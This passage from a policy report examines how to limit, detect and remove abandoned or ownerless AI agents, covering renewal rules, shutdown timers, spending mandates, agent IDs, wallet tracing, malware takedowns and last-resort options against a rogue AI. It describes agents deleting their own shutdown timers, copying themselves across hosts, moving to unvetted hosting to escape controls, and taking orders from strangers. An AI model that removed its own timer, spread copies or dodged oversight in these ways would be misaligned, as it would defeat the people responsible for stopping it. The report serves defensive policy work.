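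Renewal is also tedious, and careful owners will sometimes forget it, as they would a proof-of-control test. An owner with 20 agents must renew permissions 1,040 times a year. @IT reports NIST's concern that people who receive constant requests for approval start granting them without looking. An owner might also write a script to renew everything automatically. The script would keep working after her death, so the limit would not stop her abandoned agents.

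### Shutdown when nobody responds

An expired credential cuts an agent off from a service but leaves its program running. Automatic shutdown stops the program when the deployer has been silent for too long. The deployer can set a timer, the developer can build one into the agent's software, or a host can apply one to every account that runs an agent. Automatic shutdown serves much the same purpose as Stone and Stone's proof-of-control test, but without a regulator having to ask.

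IMDA recommends a weaker version, in which the system refuses an agent's actions by default when the people who should approve them are unreachable. This does not affect actions that somebody has already approved. Under the default settings IMDA describes for CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, a user's permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If the user died, CodeBuddy would need new approval to edit files in its next session, but it could still run any commands the user had permanently approved.

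A timer will sometimes stop an agent whose owner is on holiday or in hospital. Stopping suddenly can also do damage, for example if a shop has taken payment for licences it has not yet delivered. A timer that works in stages might warn the owner after 14 days, stop the agent taking new orders after 21, and shut it down after 30, once it has dealt with existing orders. That would have shut down the licence agent by 31 January. The delay would do much more harm if the agent were already cheating people when its owner disappeared.

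The timer has to be somewhere the agent cannot change it. The matplotlib agent could edit the file that set its own personality, and an agent with that kind of access might delete a timer too. An agent that revises its code to finish more work might remove the timer because it keeps interrupting, even if the agent has no wish to survive. A timer run by the host avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover a copy on another company's machine.

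The sign of life also has to come from a person. Google, for example, lets account holders choose a period of inactivity after which it alerts people they have named. If an agent checked the dead woman's email every morning, her account might look active for years.

Running time may be worth limiting even while the owner is alive. IMDA advises OpenClaw users not to leave an agent unsupervised for long periods. Marín and Chaudhary cite a simulation of 847 workflows in which agents' success at their tasks fell by 42 per cent, with the decline typically starting after 73 interactions. This supports restarting or checking agents often, though they may behave differently at work than in a simulation. Some companies would find such a limit expensive. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain systems and is the subject of an IMDA case study, has 26 agents running around the clock.

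### Spending mandates

A budget cap limits how much an agent spends, while a mandate can also limit what it buys. Google announced the payment standard AP2 in September 2025 and described mandates as digitally signed records of what a customer has allowed her agent to buy. If she won't be there to approve a purchase, she can set a maximum price and a time limit in advance. Sellers and payment companies can then check the purchase against the mandate.

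The basic exchange in x402, Coinbase's standard for stablecoin payments, does not require a signed mandate from a person. Any spending limit therefore has to come from the wallet's settings or from how much money the deployer puts in the wallet.

Gong argues that checking whether a person or account had authorisation is no longer enough, and that every economically important step must also stay within the mandate. That is harder to check when an agent buys data from a second agent and pays a third to carry out a trade, because a mistake could occur anywhere in the chain.

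IMDA describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, strictly limits the agent that runs its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that includes a ceiling on the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Sealed hardware blocks any payment outside the credential's terms. If the director left and nobody took over, the agent would have no authority to pay anyone the next month. This protection gives the director another task every month and may delay payroll if she sets the margin too low.

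Mandates that check each payment separately are easier to get around. Marín and Chaudhary give the example of five transfers of $4,800 to the same destination. A limit of $5,000 per payment would let all five through, $24,000 in total, while a limit of $10,000 a week would block the third.

No spending limit of this kind would have directly prevented the licence fraud, because the agent did the harm by taking money rather than spending it. A mandate could have stopped the agent from paying its host, but only if the host required one. The expiry date would also have mattered, because a mandate that the corporation had signed for the whole year would have remained valid after the corporation dissolved, with nobody watching closely enough to cancel it.

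### Customer checks on computing and models

Banks must find out who their customers are, and cloud and model companies can do the same. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its models through its programming interface. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Identity checks give the company someone to contact when an agent misbehaves and the police someone to look for. They may also keep banned customers from opening new accounts.

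Honest customers lose time and privacy, and those without the right documents may lose access. The company also has to protect a large collection of identity documents from thieves.

An identity check at sign-up does almost nothing about abandoned agents. An operator who later dies would have passed it with her own name and address, and her death wouldn't change the result. A criminal can get past the check by using stolen documents or paying somebody else to open the account. A customer can avoid the model company's check by running an open-weight model, though she may still face one when she rents a machine.

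Identity checks would help more with abandonment if the company combined them with renewal. The company would then know whose approval it needed, and could insist on a physical security key.

### Making automated purchases harder

Qu and colleagues propose looking for signs that an agent is operating alone instead of checking who opened its account. They suggest that governments and companies watch for unusual patterns of automated computing purchases, make fully automated participation more expensive, and use CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) or human approval in sensitive settings. Hosts and online platforms would apply most of these measures.

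Watching for unusual purchases will produce many false alarms, because ordinary businesses also buy servers automatically when they get busy. Suppose a host has a million customer accounts, of which 100 belong to ownerless agents, and its detector flags 90 of those 100 and 1 per cent of the rest. That makes about 10,000 flagged accounts, of which fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an ownerless agent. The host could reasonably ask all 10,000 customers to confirm that somebody is in charge, but not shut down all their accounts.

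A modest fee could be enough to stop agents from spreading. The fraudulent agents that gain $5 a day can each afford a $30 copy every six days. If copies last eight days on average before somebody removes them, each makes about 1.3 others, and the lineage tends to grow. If the host adds a $20 charge for opening an account, a copy costs $50 and takes ten days to afford. Each copy then makes only 0.8 others on average, so the lineage eventually dies out.

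A $20 charge per account would cost a company that opens 1,000 accounts a year $20,000. A deposit that the host returned after a few months would cost honest customers less, while still tying up the money an agent needs to copy itself quickly. Neither would help against an agent that earns $100 a day or breaks into machines instead of renting them.

CAPTCHAs are probably the weakest of the three measures, and they inconvenience human users. Agents are getting better at the visual tasks CAPTCHAs use, and an agent that cannot solve one can pay a person to do it.

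### Voluntary guidance and little measurement

Neither Singapore's guidance nor NIST's makes these limits compulsory. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework is for organisations, so it isn't aimed at a private investor who sets up an agent at home.

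NIST's work is at an earlier stage. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that NIST launched a programme of technical standards for agents in February. According to Biometric Update, NIST accepts that today's technology does not fully satisfy all ten of its October principles, and a practical guide is still to come.

A third set of American recommendations came out on 16 October, after the summer's break-ins. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for AI because a September executive order requires federal agencies to do so. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to deployers. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*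 lists some of the measures, including single-use machines, lists of approved network addresses, restrictions on anything that could restart an agent later, and ways to terminate agents quickly. If a deployer followed these measures, an abandoned agent would have very little left to run on.

But the agencies were concerned with agents that misbehave rather than agents left unattended. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The dead woman's agent did not meet that definition merely by continuing to trade after her death. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

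There is little evidence about how well any of these limits works. Some of the companies in IMDA's framework report savings. The automation company Dayos, for example, reports saving $121,000 a year in licensing costs by replacing its old IT ticketing system with an agent. Such savings are a reason to use agents, but they don't measure how much harm the limits prevented. Marín and Chaudhary designed a system that monitors agents and tightens their limits as risk grows, but they leave measuring its performance to later work. A host could test the renewal rule fairly cheaply by applying it to half its new agent accounts and counting how many unattended agents remained in each half after a year.

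### Forgetful owners and criminals

The same limit can be effective against abandonment and nearly useless against crime, because a criminal is there to respond to it.

| Limit | Abandoned agent | Criminal who will renew, pay and lie |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget cap | Stops it, unless it has its own income | He raises the cap |
| Weekly renewal by a named person | Stops its access within 7 days, unless it can renew or replace its permissions | He renews, perhaps under a false name |
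| Automatic shutdown | Stops it after the waiting period | He responds in time |
| Mandate with an end date | Stops purchases that require a mandate | He signs a new one |
| Identity check at sign-up | Little effect, because the deployer passed it | Slows him down and may leave a trail |
| Fees on new accounts | Slow its copying | Add to his costs |

Requiring weekly renewal could stop a criminal's agent from continuing to run after he is no longer involved, although it would not catch him. If police arrest him or he forgets to renew the agent's permissions, they expire within seven days unless an accomplice or script renews them. Arresting him would then usually end the fraud, as it would if he had used an ordinary tool.

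Someone who wants to release an agent is harder to deal with than either of them, because she can look for a host without such limits or leave the agent what it needs to meet them.

### Hosting that no single company controls

Some services let many independent owners rent out their machines for cryptocurrency. An agent with an open-weight model could run on these machines without an account at OpenAI or Amazon. Critics of central controls conclude that such controls are useless, but Qu and colleagues think they would make persistent agents rarer.

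Some agents may escape the controls this way, but that is a poor reason not to have them. Most people who forget an agent did not choose its host to avoid a renewal rule, and the agent will usually stay where they left it. The dead woman rented an ordinary server. Her agent would have to find and pay another host and move there before her permissions lapsed, and there is no sign in the example that she had prepared it to do so.

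The limits achieve less if the remaining agents can copy themselves. Suppose people abandon 1,000 harmful agents and the limits stop 950 of them. If none of the remaining 50 can copy itself, the limits have permanently cut the number by 95 per cent. If all of them can, and their number doubles every seven days, there will be 1,000 again in about 30 days. The limits would then have given defenders about a month, which helps only if somebody uses it to find the remaining agents.

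Decentralised hosting also has its own controls. Every machine has an owner who can disconnect it, and the service that matches owners with customers can set conditions. Spore.fun's agents kept their keys in sealed hardware, yet its developers could still shut them down. An agent may also depend on ordinary companies for other things, such as the platform where it finds customers or the stablecoin it holds.

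The objection is strongest for criminals and for people who release agents on purpose. If large hosts become stricter, these people have more reason to move to services that don't vet their customers, where investigators may find it harder to get help. Stricter rules could therefore reduce the number of ownerless agents but leave a larger share of them where they are difficult to stop.

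## Finding and stopping agents that are already loose

Some agents will get past every limit on money, access and running time, and someone will have to remove them. Suppose the dead woman's trading agent has copied itself to two more servers, each rented from a different company, and all three copies are posting false rumours about coins. To stop them, an authority would have to notice the agent, find out whether anyone controls it, trace its machines and money, remove every copy, and check that none is left.

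### Noticing the agent

The first sign would probably be fraud complaints from people who lost money on a coin. A social-media company might also see several accounts spreading the same rumour shortly before one wallet sold the coin, but neither the victims nor the company would have reason to suspect that the person behind the accounts was dead.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes using two established kinds of intelligence work to find AI systems that have slipped out of control. Open-source intelligence uses public material, such as posts and company records, and cyber threat intelligence studies hackers' tools and habits. The paper argues that theoretical models help people anticipate a loss of control but are poorly suited to spotting one as it happens. It doesn't cover misuse, but fraud investigators could watch for misuse and loss of control at the same time.

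An agent that trades lawfully, or waits on a cheap server for work, gives nobody a reason to complain, so authorities would probably not find it until it did harm.

### Who has to report a loose agent

An authority might also hear about an agent from the developer of its model. Three sets of rules call for developers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
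|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similarly large models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Companies that signed it and whose models pose "systemic risk" | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act duties behind it since August 2026 |

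An abandoned agent run by a small deployer would usually fall outside all three, because they put the duty on the model's developer and the dead woman was only a user. If her agent runs on an open-weight model, the developer cannot see what it is doing and would have nothing to report.

Under SB 53, losing control of a model must also cause death or bodily injury to count as a critical safety incident. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. False rumours about a coin would be very unlikely to reach either threshold. California must also accept reports from the public, so a victim could send one, but the same definition of an incident would apply.

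The EU code addresses escape more directly. It gives a company five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach, and it expressly counts a model copying its own weights out of the company's systems as such a breach. This would cover a large developer whose own model escaped, but not a hobbyist's agent that installed a second copy of a model anyone can download.

Governments have also begun to set up ways to warn one another. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help if copies of an agent were running in both countries, but somebody would first have to tell one of the governments about the agent, and the channel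 doesn't require small deployers to do so.

### Finding out whether anyone is in charge

*Infinite Potential*, a report by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND found that identifying the attacker was key to shaping the international response. Officials might retaliate against a country they wrongly blamed. They also could not negotiate with or threaten the agents' owner, who was missing.

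Less is at stake with the trading agent, and the authority can start blocking its posts before it knows who is behind them. But if the agent has a living owner, that person could shut down all three copies in a minute, so it is worth trying to find them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running agent a unique identifier linked to information such as the company that runs it, its past incidents, and any agents that created it or that it created. If an agent began flooding discussion forums with spam, the forums could use the ID to alert that company, which could investigate, shut the agent down and tell the user. The forums could already block the agent's access key or internet address, but this would not stop it from moving on to other services.

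The links between agents would help investigators trace copies of an agent. In another of the paper's examples, an agent makes scam phone calls through several sub-agents that run on different companies' systems. Police who traced one call could follow the sub-agent's ID back to the original agent and its user.

Both examples need somebody to cooperate. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a company might ignore the alerts, and that users could run agents themselves or choose companies that do not issue IDs. The dead woman ran her own agent on a rented server, so no company would have given it an ID. For such users, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service, similar to the one that gives websites their security certificates, but leave the details to later work. Even with an ID, the agent could install a copy without linking it to the original.

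A criminal's agent could also use someone else's ID if the system did not verify IDs properly, and the police might then accuse an innocent user. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments with IDs, which they think are most worthwhile where agents make large payments or contact people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a related proposal called identity binding, which means checking a person's or company's identity and linking it to the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when necessary, much as internet providers can identify a customer for a criminal investigation. This would give the authority the dead woman's name and perhaps lead it to her executor. It would not help trace an agent whose deployer never took part.

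Services could refuse unregistered agents access or limit how much they can do. Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, which a service could close during an outbreak without cutting off its human customers. But an agent that could pass for a person would use the human channel instead. The paper also warns that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them.

Public registers have the same gap. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for tiered registration. The basic tier would give an agent an identifier. The next would record its purpose, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy, and give the deployer some legal protection in return. That protection might attract a careful business, but probably not somebody who planned to release an agent. The paper also points out that the EU's existing register misses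 agents outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which are probably the majority.

Even a complete register would go out of date when a deployer died. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) recommends recording who authorised an agent, what it was allowed to do and how that permission passed from one system to another. Such a record would show that the woman had authorised the trading, but the authority would still have to find out whether she was alive.

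If nobody answers, the authority has to decide how long to wait before concluding that no one is in charge. Months without a login or a withdrawal from the wallet would suggest this, but a careful criminal might also leave his profits alone and ignore official letters. To get around this problem, the authority could suspend the agent and then borrow a procedure from American forfeiture law. When the government wants to keep property linked to a crime, it can publish a notice online for 30 days and wait for someone to claim it. An honest owner of the agent could answer a similar notice and explain, and a criminal could not answer it without identifying himself.

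### Tracing the machines and the money

The agent's payments may lead investigators to its machines. Most blockchains are public, so anyone who knows the address of the agent's wallet can see where its money goes. If the wallet makes regular payments to three hosting companies, investigators can ask each company which server those payments cover. Even if each copy of the agent has its own wallet, investigators can find those wallets if the original one funded them, because those transfers are public too. The payments are much harder to trace if the agent uses a mixing service or a cryptocurrency designed for privacy.

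Investigators would do best to freeze the agent's money first, because any surviving copy could use it to rent a replacement. Each copy would still run until the hosting it had already paid for ran out, so investigators could then ask all three companies to suspend the agent's servers at the same hour. Freezing the money would not work if the agent held Bitcoin.

Copies on stolen machines leave no such trail, since they don't pay for hosting. Investigators would have to look for their network traffic or for traces of their program, as they do with ordinary malware.

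### Deleting software from other people's machines

Police have already removed a program that kept spreading after its operators had stopped using it. PlugX is a family of malware that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid a group of hackers to develop one version. In 2020 the hackers added a feature that spread it through USB drives, and they later abandoned the server that controlled it. The infected computers kept trying to contact that server, and the malware kept copying itself onto new drives.

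In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's internet address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 different addresses contacted it every day. Over six months, nearly 2.5 million addresses from more than 170 countries contacted it. One computer can use several addresses, so the number of infected machines was probably lower.

Whoever held the server's address could send commands to the worm, including one that made it delete itself. Sekoia could have sent that command to every infected computer, but it had no permission to change other people's computers, so it offered to let each country's authorities decide. French police began a clean-up in July 2024. In the US, the FBI obtained nine warrants, tested the command to make sure it did no damage, and had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers by January 2025.

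The warrants depended on a 2016 change to American court rules. A judge can usually authorise searches only in her own district, but the new rule lets her authorise remote access to hacked computers in five or more districts. Investigators must make a reasonable effort to notify the owners. The FBI did this through internet providers because it knew the computers' IP addresses but not always who owned the computers.

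This rule would only partly suit ownerless agents. Investigators would need it for copies that had broken into other people's machines, but not for the trading agent, because its hosts own the servers and can suspend a customer who breaks their terms. The rule applies to investigations of a crime in which somebody knowingly damages a computer. If the agent acted without being told to, a court might have to decide whether anyone had done so. Investigators seldom know at first who is responsible, so that question would probably cause more trouble for a prosecutor than for an officer seeking a first warrant.

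An American warrant does not authorise the FBI to change a computer in another country. Governments could act separately against the PlugX worm because it did not evade removal. But agents that could rent or break into new machines might spread again from any country that was slow to respond.

The technical part would also be harder, because an AI agent might have no central server and no built-in command to delete itself. Investigators could try to persuade it to stop with a message, since researchers have persuaded agents to take orders from strangers. They would have to test the message first, because an agent that misunderstood it might delete the machine owner's files instead.

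The same method has worked on a much larger network with living operators. In August 2023 the FBI and its partners in Europe took down Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 infected computers that ransomware gangs used to get into victims' systems. Over 200,000 of the computers were in the US. The FBI redirected the computers to its own servers, which sent them a program that removed Qakbot. The US also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Nobody was under arrest when the operation was announced.

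### Paying people to hunt agents

Governments may not have enough staff to look for agents one by one. Stone and Stone suggest paying bounties, as Florida does for pythons. Florida's hunters receive an hourly wage plus $50 for a python of at least four feet, with more for each extra foot, and $200 for an active nest. A judge or an agency would first declare an AI-driven machine abandoned and could then publish its tag number, so that hunters knew they were allowed to capture or destroy it.

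Licence fees would pay for the bounties. If one registered agent in 1,000 needed hunting down each year and the bounty were $5,000, an annual fee of $5 per agent would cover it. If the same number of unregistered agents also needed hunting down, the fee would have to be $10, and registered owners would be paying for people who had avoided the register.

A large bounty would also tempt people to set agents loose so that they could claim it. A hunter could launch an agent for a few dollars, then collect $5,000 for deleting it. Stone and Stone also consider holding each machine's fee in escrow for whoever captures that machine. This would remove the temptation, because a dishonest owner would only get his own money back, but a $5,000 bounty would then require a $5,000 fee.

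Unlike a python hunter, who hands over a dead snake, someone paid to delete an agent may have kept a copy or left one running. If the government paid for every copy, hunters would earn more by waiting for the agent to multiply. Most hunters also have no right to access other people's computers. It would be safer to pay them once for information that leads to an agent's hosts and wallets, and to leave removal to the hosts and police.

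### Last resorts

These methods assume that investigators can deal with an agent machine by machine. Vermeer's RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), considers what the US could do if they couldn't. It covers only an AI that has spread around the world, or is about to, and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe, so nobody would use its options against a fraudulent trading agent.

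The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. The pulse from one explosion is strong enough to do this over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland US would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so large data centres might survive while the electricity grid failed. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for an attack and respond in kind.

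Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would disrupt finance, public safety and much else. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- **Routing:** the largest network companies would withdraw the announcements that tell traffic where to go. The US would need control of nearly all of these companies, and most are probably based abroad.
- **Domain names:** the US would shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of their 12 operators have their headquarters in the US, so this may be easier. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
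- **Physical connections:** workers would disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key cables could disrupt most traffic, though some would find another route.

None of these would delete any copies. People would still have to find the copies and organise the search without the internet.

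The remaining option is to send other AI programs after the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself everywhere and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, hunter/killer AI, would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Governments could run the hunter in large data centres, while the rogue AI might have only the machines it could break into. But the hunter might lose if it were strictly limited, and removing those limits might let it escape control too. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) likewise predicts that an effective hunter would need to be about as unconstrained as its target.

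Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. More practically, he concludes that governments should agree on plans in advance, because coordinated local action would do less damage than a sudden global measure by one country. If investigators can identify the machines, he would rather cut the power to a group of data centres than set off a nuclear weapon. Such planning would also help with less serious cases, such as an agent with three copies running in three countries.

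### Checking that it is gone

Computers still infected with the PlugX worm kept contacting the server that sent the deletion command, so investigators could count the remaining infections. The command did not clean USB drives that were unplugged at the time, and plugging one in later could infect a computer again. Sekoia found a way to clean drives that were plugged in, but considered it riskier because it meant changing people's files.

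Investigators can't get such a count for agents without a central server. They could watch the known wallets and accounts, and ask hosts to scan for the same program. They would then have to decide how long to go without seeing any activity before concluding that no copies are left. Suppose a surviving copy does something visible at random, once every ten days on average. The chance that it does nothing visible for 30 days is about 5 per cent. If it acts only once every 100 days on average, that chance is 74 per cent, and investigators would have to wait about 300 days to be equally confident.

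People would be under pressure to stop looking sooner. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a surviving AI would probably not reveal itself, and that people would be tempted to switch disabled systems back on before they were sure it was gone. A hosting company that had suspended a whole data centre would lose money every day. Gulf News reports that schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to fix weaknesses in their software, so some machines would also remain easy to reinfect.

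### When there is nobody to arrest

Most of these steps also work against human criminals, and some work better against an agent with no owner.

| Step | Living criminal | Ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for fraud and intrusions | Works | Works once the agent does visible harm |
| Contacting the registered owner | He may lie or ignore it | May work if the owner forgot the agent, but not if she is dead |
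| Freezing the money | Hurts him, but he may have more elsewhere | Stops the agent from renting machines if it has no other funds |
| Removing the software | Works until he rebuilds it | Permanent if no copy survives |
| Arrest | Can stop him and provide evidence | Not available |

Qakbot shows why it matters to arrest a botnet's operator if there is one. Within four months of the 2023 takedown, Microsoft saw new emails spreading the malware. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a Russian man, Rustam Gallyamov, who was not in custody, with leading the group. They alleged that he had continued his attacks by other methods after losing the botnet. If nobody had been behind Qakbot and no working copy had survived, the takedown would have ended it.

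When there is nobody to arrest, investigators also lose a source of information, because a suspect may hand over passwords or say where the other servers are. With the trading agent, the best substitute is the first server they find, because its files may contain the wallet key, the agent's instructions and the addresses of the other two copies. The host should therefore save the contents before deleting anything. If the agent keeps its keys in sealed hardware, as Spore.fun's agents did, even the host may be unable to read them.
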